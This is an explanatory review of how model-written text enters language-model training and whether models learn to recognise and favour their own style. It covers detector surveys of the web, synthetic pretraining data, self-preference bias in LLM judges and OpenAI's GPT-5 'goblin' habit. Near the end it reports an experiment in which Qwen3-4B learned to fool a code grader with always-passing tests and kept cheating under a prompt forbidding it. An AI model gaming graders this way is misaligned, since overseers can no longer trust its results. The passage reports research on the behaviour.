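# Training on model-generated text: whether language models learn to recognise and favour their own style

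## How model-written text reaches training data, and what recognising one's own style would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Until late 2022, people had written almost all of it, but language models now write a good deal of it. Developers collect some of this output by accident when they scrape the web, and they generate some of it on purpose. "Model-written text" means anything a language model produced or substantially rewrote. Developers who train on such text usually call it synthetic data.

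The best-known worry about this practice is model collapse, in which models that learn from one another's output over several generations lose rare content first, then variety and accuracy. A less familiar worry concerns taste. A model that learns from text like its own might become able to pick that text out, and might rate it above other writing. Since developers now use models to grade answers and to score training data, the taste could feed itself. Written out as a chain, the claim runs:

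1. More and more model-written text enters training.
2. Models learn its style.
3. A model can tell its own text from other text.
4. It favours that text.
5. Its output re-enters training, and the effect grows.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Developers might filter out model-written text. A model might produce a style fluently but be unable to recognise it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), for example, models had to say which of ten systems had written a passage, and their answers were close to random guessing. A model might also recognise its own text but rate it no higher than other text, or rate it higher for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Even a real preference might not keep growing with each round of training. If every round includes enough new human writing, the effect could level off while it is still modest.

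### Pretraining, base models and post-training

A language model could come to favour its own style at different stages of training. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which will continue a recipe, a court ruling or a forum argument and has no particular style of its own.

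Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), show it pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference training), or reward it for producing answers that score well (reinforcement learning). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that a base model has no incentive to recognise its own writing, because its outputs during pretraining never become its inputs. Post-training, by contrast, usually adjusts only the assistant's side of the conversation, and an assistant writing a long answer reads its own earlier words at every step. On this view, even a large amount of model-written text in the pretraining data would not be enough to produce self-recognition.

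St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that pretraining data now contain human text, machine text and comparisons between the two, which could teach a model something about what machine text looks like before post-training. They suggest that post-training could also encourage recognition, because a model that can spot fake assistant messages is harder to fool with attacks that plant such messages in a conversation. Their experiments measure recognition but do not establish where it comes from.

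Pretraining and later training are also becoming harder to distinguish. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, presents a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, including questions, answers and worked reasoning. Models trained on it follow instructions without any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so calling them base models is technically correct but rather misleading. Other developers now include reasoning traces and other model output in their pretraining data, so a result about an older base model may not apply to a new one.

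### Three routes back into training

Model-written text can enter training data by accident through web pages, which developers crawl themselves or take from Common Crawl, a public archive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This text comes from many models and versions, and people have often edited it. A new model trained on it probably learns a style closer to an average of chatbots than to any single chatbot's.

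Developers also use models to generate training text deliberately. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of training. They used a model to rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions or sets of maths problems. The resulting 486-billion-token dataset outperformed the earlier synthetic datasets they compared it with. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a family of models for which the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. The largest model in the family was trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

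Rephrasing aims to keep a source page's content and change how it is expressed, so the style is what the model adds. That style can be narrow. When the PleIAs team prompted one large model with rotating instructions to write questions, the phrasings and formats collapsed into a small range. As *It's All Training* explains, the team ended up training a separate model to write questions and forcing variety along six axes, including the imagined user, the difficulty and the language.

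The model-written text in a model's training data often comes from another developer's model. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, attributes about 70 percent of the model's pretraining corpus to Nemotron, a collection that NVIDIA released. Much of Nemotron is crawled text, but one component consists of synthetic questions and answers. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another model that used this component, traces those questions and answers to Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Motif 3 therefore learned partly from other models' writing, and if it learned to favour that style, "self-preference" would be an inaccurate term for the result.

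Model-written text reaches training data most directly when a developer samples many answers from its own model, scores them, and fine-tunes the same model or its successor on the good ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of a verbal habit in the company's GPT-5 models, describes how this process can strengthen a quirk. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers share a distinctive word. The word then appears more often in the model's sampled answers, those answers go into the fine-tuning data, and the model becomes even more likely to use the word. The model doesn't have to recognise its own style for this to happen, because the reward determines which answers are kept.

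One developer can use all these routes at once. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about Claude Opus 5 for the European Union market, lists Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, and synthetic data from language models, including Anthropic models that are not on the market. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and a chat includes the model's replies. The summary does not give the proportion of data from each source.

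### Surprise, perplexity and entropy

Researchers have a standard way to measure how familiar a text is to a model. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it just before it appeared. A token with probability 1 has zero surprise, and rarer tokens have more. Perplexity averages surprise over a text of $T$ tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

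Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. These need not add up to 1, since each belongs to a different position. The surprises, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average is 0.92, and the exponential of 0.92 is about 2.5. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time.

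Output entropy looks at the same probabilities before the next token arrives. It measures how widely the model spreads its bets:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. If the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04. If it gives one candidate 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the prediction is more confident and the entropy is only 0.17.

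The two quantities meet when a model reads its own writing. A model writes by drawing tokens from its own probabilities, so the average surprise of its own text, at each position, is exactly its entropy. For text by another writer B, the average surprise to model A is

$$H(B) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B \,\|\, A)$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far B's probabilities differ from A's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Suppose A gives three words 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and B gives the same words 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A's own choices surprise it by 1.04 on average, and B's by 1.21. The mismatch costs 0.17. This is the usual case for two models of similar variety, and it is why a model's own text tends to look familiar to it.

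This is only a tendency, though. Text from a writer who always picked the word A rated most likely would have a surprise of 0.69, making it less surprising to A than A's own text.

Real models mostly behave this way. G. and Lindsey had five assistant models read answers to the same 20 prompts from all five, and every model had its lowest output entropy on its own answers. But the context matters a great deal. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, then compared the perplexity each model gave to its own summaries and to human ones. With the original prompt in view, the model's own summary had the lower perplexity in at least 97% of random pairs of one human and one model summary. Without the prompt, the figure dropped to between 32% and 52%, where chance would give 50%. For one model, Ministral-3-8B,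 the human summaries now tended to have the lower perplexity, perhaps because similar text was in its training data.

This makes sense because the model generated its summary using probabilities that depended on the article, and those probabilities change when the sentence appears alone. It is also a problem for the chain of claims, since text on the web rarely comes with the prompt that produced it. A model's own old output in a crawl may well be no more predictable to it than a journalist's writing.

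Ardoin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads. Even without the prompt, the classifier distinguished the models' own summaries from human ones almost perfectly. The activations therefore carry information about a text's origin, but the result doesn't show whether the model itself can use it, because the classifier was a separate tool trained on labelled examples.

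### Familiar text, claimed text and preferred text

Measuring a model's perplexity on a text, asking it whether it wrote the text, and asking it which of two texts is better are three different measurements. The first doesn't involve asking the model anything. Much of the confusion about this topic comes from treating them as interchangeable.

Self-recognition means that a model tells its own output from text by people or other models more often than chance would allow. Familiarity alone does not produce it. In G. (2026), *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged whether it had written various short texts. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written news summaries that it had generated at ordinary sampling settings. The probability was near zero for famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it had memorised and read with very low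 entropy. Predictability still mattered, however. When the same model wrote as 22 characters, from librarian to dragon, the assistant was less inclined to claim a text the higher its uncertainty in reading it was relative to that of the character that had written it (a correlation of −0.81).

A model may also identify its own text correctly without considering style. If it uses the quality heuristic, it attributes a text to itself because the text looks good. A strong model that does this will score well when the other texts come from weaker models and badly when they come from better ones. St. Amand and colleagues therefore use two nearly identical prompts, one about authorship and one about quality, to check how closely the answers correlate.

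One kind of recognition doesn't involve style. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can compare the words in their answer with what they were about to write, as recorded in their internal activity. This could reveal words that somebody else has inserted into the answer. It has no obvious use on an arbitrary web page, because the model has no earlier intention to compare with the text.

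A model that rates its own answers highly may simply be right, so self-preference means rating one's own output above equally good text from another source. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measure this with a ratio in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They count how often an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers, rates its own output more generously than the correct verdict allows, and divide that rate by the judge's rate for unrelated models' output. A judge that wrongly passes 30 percent of its own failures and 20 percent of other models' failures gets 1.5, while a judge that is equally lenient to all models gets 1.

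A model could have such a bias without being able to recognise its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six early open models with human raters and found that four of them favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the answer was their own. Such a judge would score its own text higher merely because that text tends to be familiar to it.

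### Which self?

"Self" can mean this exact model, its family, or AI in general, as St. Amand and colleagues point out. Even "this exact model" is hard to define. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was about as likely to label its base model's summaries as self-written as it was to label its own that way, and G. suggests that it recognises the assistant character shaped by post-training. Pombal and colleagues compute a separate ratio for a judge's relatives, such as the smaller and larger Gemma models, which excludes the judge itself. They concede that most models are probably related to some degree, through shared data or training on one another's output, and that there is no settled way to measure this. Motif 3 is an example of how complicated a model's ancestry can be.

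The widest meaning may matter most for the feedback loop. If models share a preference for text by any language model over human text, the loop could run without any model recognising its own style. Experiments that compare a model's own text only with human text cannot distinguish this shared preference from true self-preference. They also need text written by a different model.

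## How much of the crawled web is written by AI

The first claim in the chain is that more and more model-written text enters training. Anyone can check this for web text by running a detector over the snapshots that Common Crawl publishes. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors over 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They counted a page as AI text if a language model had written or revised it.

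### Sampling pages and correcting the detectors

A simple random sample of pages would contain few from the web's most prominent sites, so the team sampled by domain. They ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, a score that is high when many important domains link to a site, and divided the ranking into six tiers. From each snapshot they drew about 20,000 domains, including the whole top tier (around 900 domains, WordPress.org and the Internet Archive among them), and then drew pages at random within each domain. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42 percent of captures. This design over-represents prominent sites, so they weighted each group's result by its actual number of pages.

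Open Pangram, a small language model fine-tuned to separate human from AI text, scored every page. Binoculars, which isn't trained on labelled examples, scored only the pages containing English. It compares how predictable a text is to one language model with how predictable a related model's guesses are to that first model.

Both detectors make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of AI pages that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of human pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages are therefore a mixture of AI pages caught and human pages wrongly accused:

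$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

Solving for the true share gives the basic correction:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

On English text, Open Pangram has a sensitivity of about 0.725 and a specificity of 0.955. If it flags 270 of 1,000 English pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.27 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1), or 0.225 / 0.68, which is about 33 percent. Of the roughly 331 AI pages, the detector catches 240 and misses 91. It also wrongly flags 30 of the 669 human pages. The raw count is too low because the detector misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones.

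The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. Open Pangram wrongly flags 28.5 percent of human pages that mix English with another language. If it flagged 30 percent of all mixed-language pages, and its sensitivity were still 0.725, the corrected share of AI-written pages would be 3.4 percent. If the false-positive rate were really 26 percent, it would be 8.6 percent.

The team measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. To check the results, they ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of those pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged none of those 1,593, so they look like errors rather than early AI text. Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a labelled collection of AI pages from the crawl, so the team used benchmark texts instead.

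They fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model, which is more elaborate than the formula. It estimates the share of AI pages for every combination of language, length, tier and domain type, together with the detectors' error rates. Estimates for groups with few pages draw partly on data from similar groups, and the error rates can shift once after 2021. The final estimate for August 2026 is about 24 percent of pages, with a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

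The interval probably understates the total uncertainty. Some of the benchmarks contain text from 2023-era models. If the detectors miss more of what newer models write, the result would look the same in the data as a smaller amount of AI text. The second detector, Binoculars, also helped less than the design suggests. In the fitted model, it performed close to chance on individual web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

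The AI text is unevenly spread. It appears on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central tier and 27.5 percent in the least central, which is mostly small-business and personal sites. It appears on 32.8 percent of English-only pages and 17 percent of pages with no English. The share is 29.5 percent on .com domains but about 6 percent on .edu and .gov.

### Why other surveys report 10 or 35 percent

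In a Pew Research Center essay, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a much lower figure. They drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran Open Pangram on them. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35 percent did.

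These two numbers are compatible because a snapshot mixes old pages with new ones, and a page from 2015 can't contain chatbot prose. If the dated pages were typical, the numbers would imply that about 29 percent of the sample was newer than ChatGPT. But the dated pages may well not be typical. According to the methodology the Pew Research Center published with the essay, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random subset.

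In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled addresses from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest archived copy of each and ran the commercial detector Pangram v3 on its longest paragraph. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35 percent of newly published English sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

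So both 35 percent figures cover new pages, while the 24 and 10 percent figures cover all pages. The AI share of all pages can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off. This may already be happening. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all pages grew quickly between early 2025 and early 2026, but they cite work by the company Graphite in which the share among new English articles stayed roughly flat over the same period.

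The gap between Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 33 percent of English pages and Pew's 10 percent is harder to explain, since both surveys used Open Pangram on Common Crawl, a month apart. Much of the gap could come from their different denominators and from Pew's not correcting for detector error. If every capture that Visokay and colleagues excluded as too short were human, their 33 percent would shrink to about 19 percent of all captures. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.725 and a 1 percent false-positive rate would then flag about 15 percent. The surveys' different detection thresholds may explain more of the gap. Pew's threshold wrongly flagged around 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent for Visokay and colleagues', so it was probably also less likely to flag pages with light AI editing.

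A fourth survey, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), counted whole sites. The researchers ran the Binoculars detector on 15 pages from each site and trained a simple classifier on the spread of scores. Combining pages makes a weak detector much more reliable, and in their tests the method mislabelled only 0.12 percent of human-written sites. They found that models had written most of the prose on 20.9 percent of sites archived between January and July 2026, up from 2 percent in late 2022. The count excludes sites where people write the text and a model polishes it. They call the figure a lower bound because the detector misses text from the newest models.

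| Survey | What it counts | Date | Corrected for detector error? | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | Yes | About 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites | Mid-2025 | No | About 35% |
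| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly model-written prose | January–July 2026 | No, a lower bound | 20.9% |

The surveys also give some idea of the style a crawler would pick up. Bestvater and colleagues report that between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent on pages newer than ChatGPT, and constructions of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though they remain rare. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether writing styles across the web were converging and found no statistically significant trend, but they did find that AI sites resembled one another more closely in meaning than human sites did.

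### From web pages to training tokens

Even if a quarter of crawled pages contain AI text, those pages may supply more or less than a quarter of a model's training tokens. Longer pages raise the share because they supply more tokens and are more likely to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of pages with at least 300 words contain it, twice the share among pages under 150 words. But developers often pool snapshots from many years, which lowers the share because older snapshots contain less AI text. The growth rate implies that only about 11 percent of pages contained AI text in January 2025.

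Developers then discard most of what they have crawled. He and Govindan used similar steps to select pages for their survey. Of 50 million Common Crawl pages, 32 percent had at least 200 tokens of English text. Applying a set of quality rules from Dolma, an open training corpus, left 27 percent of the original pages, and removing pages that mostly repeated others on the same site left 21 percent. If AI pages repeat one another more than human pages do, deduplication lowers their share. Developers can also show a model some sources more often than others, and a corpus weighted towards well-linked sites would have an AI share closer to the top tier's 11.6 percent.

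Rules like Dolma's look for missing punctuation, repeated lines and too few common English words. They don't check whether a person or a model wrote the text, and chatbots punctuate well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed how superficial such checks can be, using text from crawler tarpits, which are programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the proportion of this text that survived curation from 16.4 to 91.9 percent.

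Other filters learn what good text looks like from examples, many of which come from models. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes two widely used filters. For the DCLM corpus, developers trained a classifier with model-written instruction data as good examples and raw web text as bad ones. For FineWeb-Edu, developers had a Llama 3 model score pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to reproduce the scores.

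*GneissWeb* (2025) trains its classifier on the most lopsided set of examples. Its 200,000 good examples include 190,000 textbooks, stories and articles that the model Mixtral wrote. The other 10,000 are web pages that a larger Mixtral model rated highly for educational quality, and the 200,000 bad examples are web pages that it rated poorly. A classifier can do well on this task by learning what makes a text informative or by learning how Mixtral writes.

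Such filters could therefore favour model-written pages. The fourth link of the chain would then operate inside the data pipeline, even if the newly trained model had no preference of its own. The recipes make this plausible but don't establish how large the effect is. Measuring it would require comparing human-written and model-written pages of equal quality.

### Removing model-written text

A developer could try to remove AI text from a crawl by deleting whatever a detector flags. With Open Pangram's error rates on English, filtering a crawl that was 33 percent AI text would leave one that was about 12 percent AI text, and would also delete 4.5 percent of the human-written pages. In other languages, the detector catches about 36 percent of AI text in benchmarks, so much more would remain.

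Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring whole batches of documents instead, so that errors on single documents average out. Their score combines three signs of model-written text: a less varied vocabulary, fewer rare word sequences, and closer agreement among several language models about how predictable each document is. They measure these on text from before chatbots to get an average, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how the three normally vary together. The score for a new corpus $C$ is its distance from that reference:

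$$s(C) = \sqrt{(f(C) - \mu)^{\mathsf{T}}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(C) - \mu)}$$

Here $f(C)$ contains the three measurements for the corpus. Using $\Sigma$ means that two signs which usually move together don't count twice.

The experiments are very small, as the authors acknowledge. When they mixed clean sentences with repetitive templates they had written by hand, the score's rank correlation with the amount of contamination was 0.93. Vocabulary variety alone correlated more strongly, at 0.97. The score could also distinguish text by four small models from clean text, but this test had only 12 documents of each kind.

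The team then tested whether filtering helps a model learn. They hid eight invented facts in a corpus that was 70 percent contaminated, removed the most suspicious parts, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. Without filtering, the model already recalled all or nearly all the facts, so filtering had little or no room to improve recall. Recall fell only when they removed 75 percent of the corpus, because this also removed the facts themselves.

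Computing time is another obstacle. On a single processor core, without the usual speed-ups, the full method takes at least 3,674 hours per billion tokens, or more than 60 million hours for a 17-trillion-token corpus. Graphics processors would reduce this a great deal, but the authors had none to test with. *SynthSentry* presents a reasonable design for a filter but does not yet show that filtering works at scale.

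### Text generated for pretraining

Many developers pay to produce model-written text, so they don't want to remove it. The April 2026 rephrasing study by Niklaus and colleagues is the most systematic account of what they gain from it. The team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on about 21 billion tokens each, normally half original web text and half rephrased text. They then averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. They varied the rewriting instructions, the model doing the rewriting and the source text.

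Plain paraphrase did not help. Text rewritten in the style of Wikipedia gave an average score of 13.1, below the 13.8 for DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus in the comparison. Rewriting pages as maths problems with worked solutions gave 15.3, tables 14.8, FAQs 14.5 and tutorials 14.3. The benefit seems to come more from reorganising the material into something like a lesson or an exercise than from smoother prose.

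A bigger rewriting model didn't help much either. With the maths instructions, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters led to a score of 15.3, and the version with 27 billion led to 14.8. Results were broadly similar when the team trained larger models, with up to 6.2 billion parameters, on the rewritten text. Variety and the choice of original text to mix in both mattered more than consistent formatting.

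If a small model rewrites web pages as usefully as a large one, developers have good reason to use the small one, which is cheaper to run. The team produced its own dataset with SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A large model trained on that data would, like Motif 3, learn another model's phrasing rather than its own.

Developers now disclose training on very large amounts of synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues cite 2 trillion rephrased tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset and hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in the pretraining of several other recent models. The highest figure is at least 8 trillion tokens, which Sirovatka and colleagues disclose for Trinity Large. VentureBeat reported that the aim for that model was to condense web text into fewer tokens, not to make its output resemble a larger model's.

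If each of those synthetic tokens appeared once, they made up nearly half of the 17 trillion tokens in the model's pretraining. The other 9 trillion or so would include any AI text that came in by accident from the web. Even if AI text made up 24 percent of those tokens, which is probably too high for a corpus that includes years of older pages, it would come to about 2 trillion, roughly a quarter of the amount added on purpose. For a model like this one, surveys of the web therefore don't measure the larger source of AI text.

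## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

Surveys of the web also miss the answers that a developer samples from its own models and uses for further training. Developers keep those answers private, so outsiders rarely learn how the answers affect a model's style. In April 2026, however, OpenAI explained that its GPT-5 models had begun to use goblins often in metaphors partly because of reused answers. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users had reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

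### Tracing the word to one personality

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff were checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. They found that "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52 percent. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

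The next increase, with GPT-5.4, was larger and had a clear pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which worked through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In the prompt for the "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of answers shows how lopsided this is:

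$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

An average Nerdy answer therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average answer from the rest of ChatGPT.

A prompt that invites odd metaphors could explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had also contributed. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

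That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how big the advantage was. The reward may also have favoured a playful style that happened to include goblins, rather than the word itself. The outcome would differ little, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a rewarded answer more likely, including any mention of goblins.

Knowing who or what gave the scores would matter more. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions only a reward signal. If a language model did the scoring, a model's preferences helped to start the habit. Even then, this would not have been a preference for the model's own writing over other people's, because the model in training wrote all the answers being compared.

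### From a rewarded style to a stronger habit

In OpenAI's feedback loop, the reward makes "goblin" more common in sampled answers, and supervised fine-tuning on those answers makes it more common still. The next batch of samples then starts from a higher rate.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could grow. Suppose 2 percent of sampled answers contain "goblin", and an answer with the word is 1.5 times as likely to enter the fine-tuning data as an answer without it. If the model reproduces the mixture it learned from, the odds of the word are multiplied by 1.5 in every round:

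$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = k^n \, \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the initial share of answers containing the word, $p_n$ is the share after $n$ rounds, and $k$ is the advantage, set here to 1.5. The share reaches about 3 percent after one round, 6 percent after three and 54 percent after ten. If $k$ is 1, the word gives an answer no advantage, and the share stays at 2 percent after any number of rounds. Reuse alone therefore tends to preserve a habit, which grows only if selection keeps favouring it.

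OpenAI found evidence for both parts of its loop, the reward and the reuse. Staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI did not publish how much of the rise came from these data and how much from reinforcement learning. It could find out by training copies of one model with only the reward, only the reused answers, both, or neither, then counting how often each copy mentions goblins.

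Reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken a verbal habit without any such reuse, depending on the choice of reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports how much a small model, Qwen3-4B, repeated short sequences of words. One form of training on a judge's scores raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. The paper's own method, which uses pairwise comparisons and a training curriculum, lowered it to 7.52.

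### Why the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. All the personalities run on one network, so training one can change the others.

The figures from everyday use are much less even. PC Gamer, reading a chart in OpenAI's account, reported that goblin mentions rose by 3,881 percent under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737 percent under Quirky, 265 percent under Friendly and 64 percent under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Some of this may be because the other prompts discourage whimsy, as an instruction to be efficient would, or because users who pick different personalities ask different questions. Still, the habit clearly didn't spread equally to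 every version of ChatGPT.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the goblin case to study when a habit learned under one system prompt carries over to others. They fine-tuned two small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using the same system prompt for every example, and then tested the models with that prompt and with others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0 percent of answers with that prompt and 39.4 percent with other prompts, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt.

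Their proposed explanation is that a model has a default character which influences all the others it can adopt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared character, while training under a more unusual prompt has a more local effect. They measured closeness by comparing the models' internal activations under each prompt before training. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, habits trained under prompts further from the default tended to be more confined, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

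On its own, this would suggest that a habit learned under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should mostly stay under that prompt. Earlier training may explain why the goblin habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained the same habit under one of three other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. This was partly because the first round had already made goblins common everywhere. But the first round also made an unrelated habit, confirming users' wrong answers, spread more widely, and the gap for that habit fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, and GPT-5.1 already had a mild goblin habit, so later Nerdy training may have built on something already shared across prompts.

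The goblin experiments used imitation, whereas OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning. In an experiment closer to OpenAI's case, the team rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems under a "Programmer" prompt, with a grader that the model could fool by writing a test that always passed. After training, the model cheated in 49.8 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that forbade cheating. A behaviour learned through reward under one prompt can therefore persist under another that prohibits it.

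GPT-5.5 had the habit even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had begun training the model before it found the cause, and the fine-tuning data already contained answers that mentioned the creatures. Such answers can pass a habit to a new model even after developers switch off the reward that produced it. But OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was still active during GPT-5.5's training, so these answers may explain only part of the habit.

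### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. A large drop was to be expected, since total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy's users had simply switched to other personalities and seen goblin mentions at the rate found there. Retiring a prompt doesn't change the model, so OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. A filter can catch this habit because it consists of visible words, but some traits pass between models through data that show no sign of them.

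To test a repair, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt while mixing in answers that the original model had given without a system prompt. The trained model still used the word in 62.7 percent of answers under the training prompt, but its rate under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.0 percent. Here, reusing sampled answers preserved the old style because the model had produced them before it acquired the habit.

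OpenAI's changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees tried the model in Codex, they immediately noticed its references to goblins, and the company added a rule to Codex's standing instructions. The rule, quoted by Willison (2026), forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the rule.

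Such a rule suppresses the habit only where someone has added it. Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such rule and confirmed the rise from its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post published shortly before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena's finding and describes a small test that mostly failed to reproduce the habit. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 was also asked whether goblins were good or bad, and it answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex instructions.

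OpenAI attributed the habit to training, although the post had presented these results as evidence against a training artefact. Direct questions about goblins missed the habit because it appeared in metaphors about other subjects. The test also shows that a model's stated opinion of a word is a poor guide to how often the model will use it.

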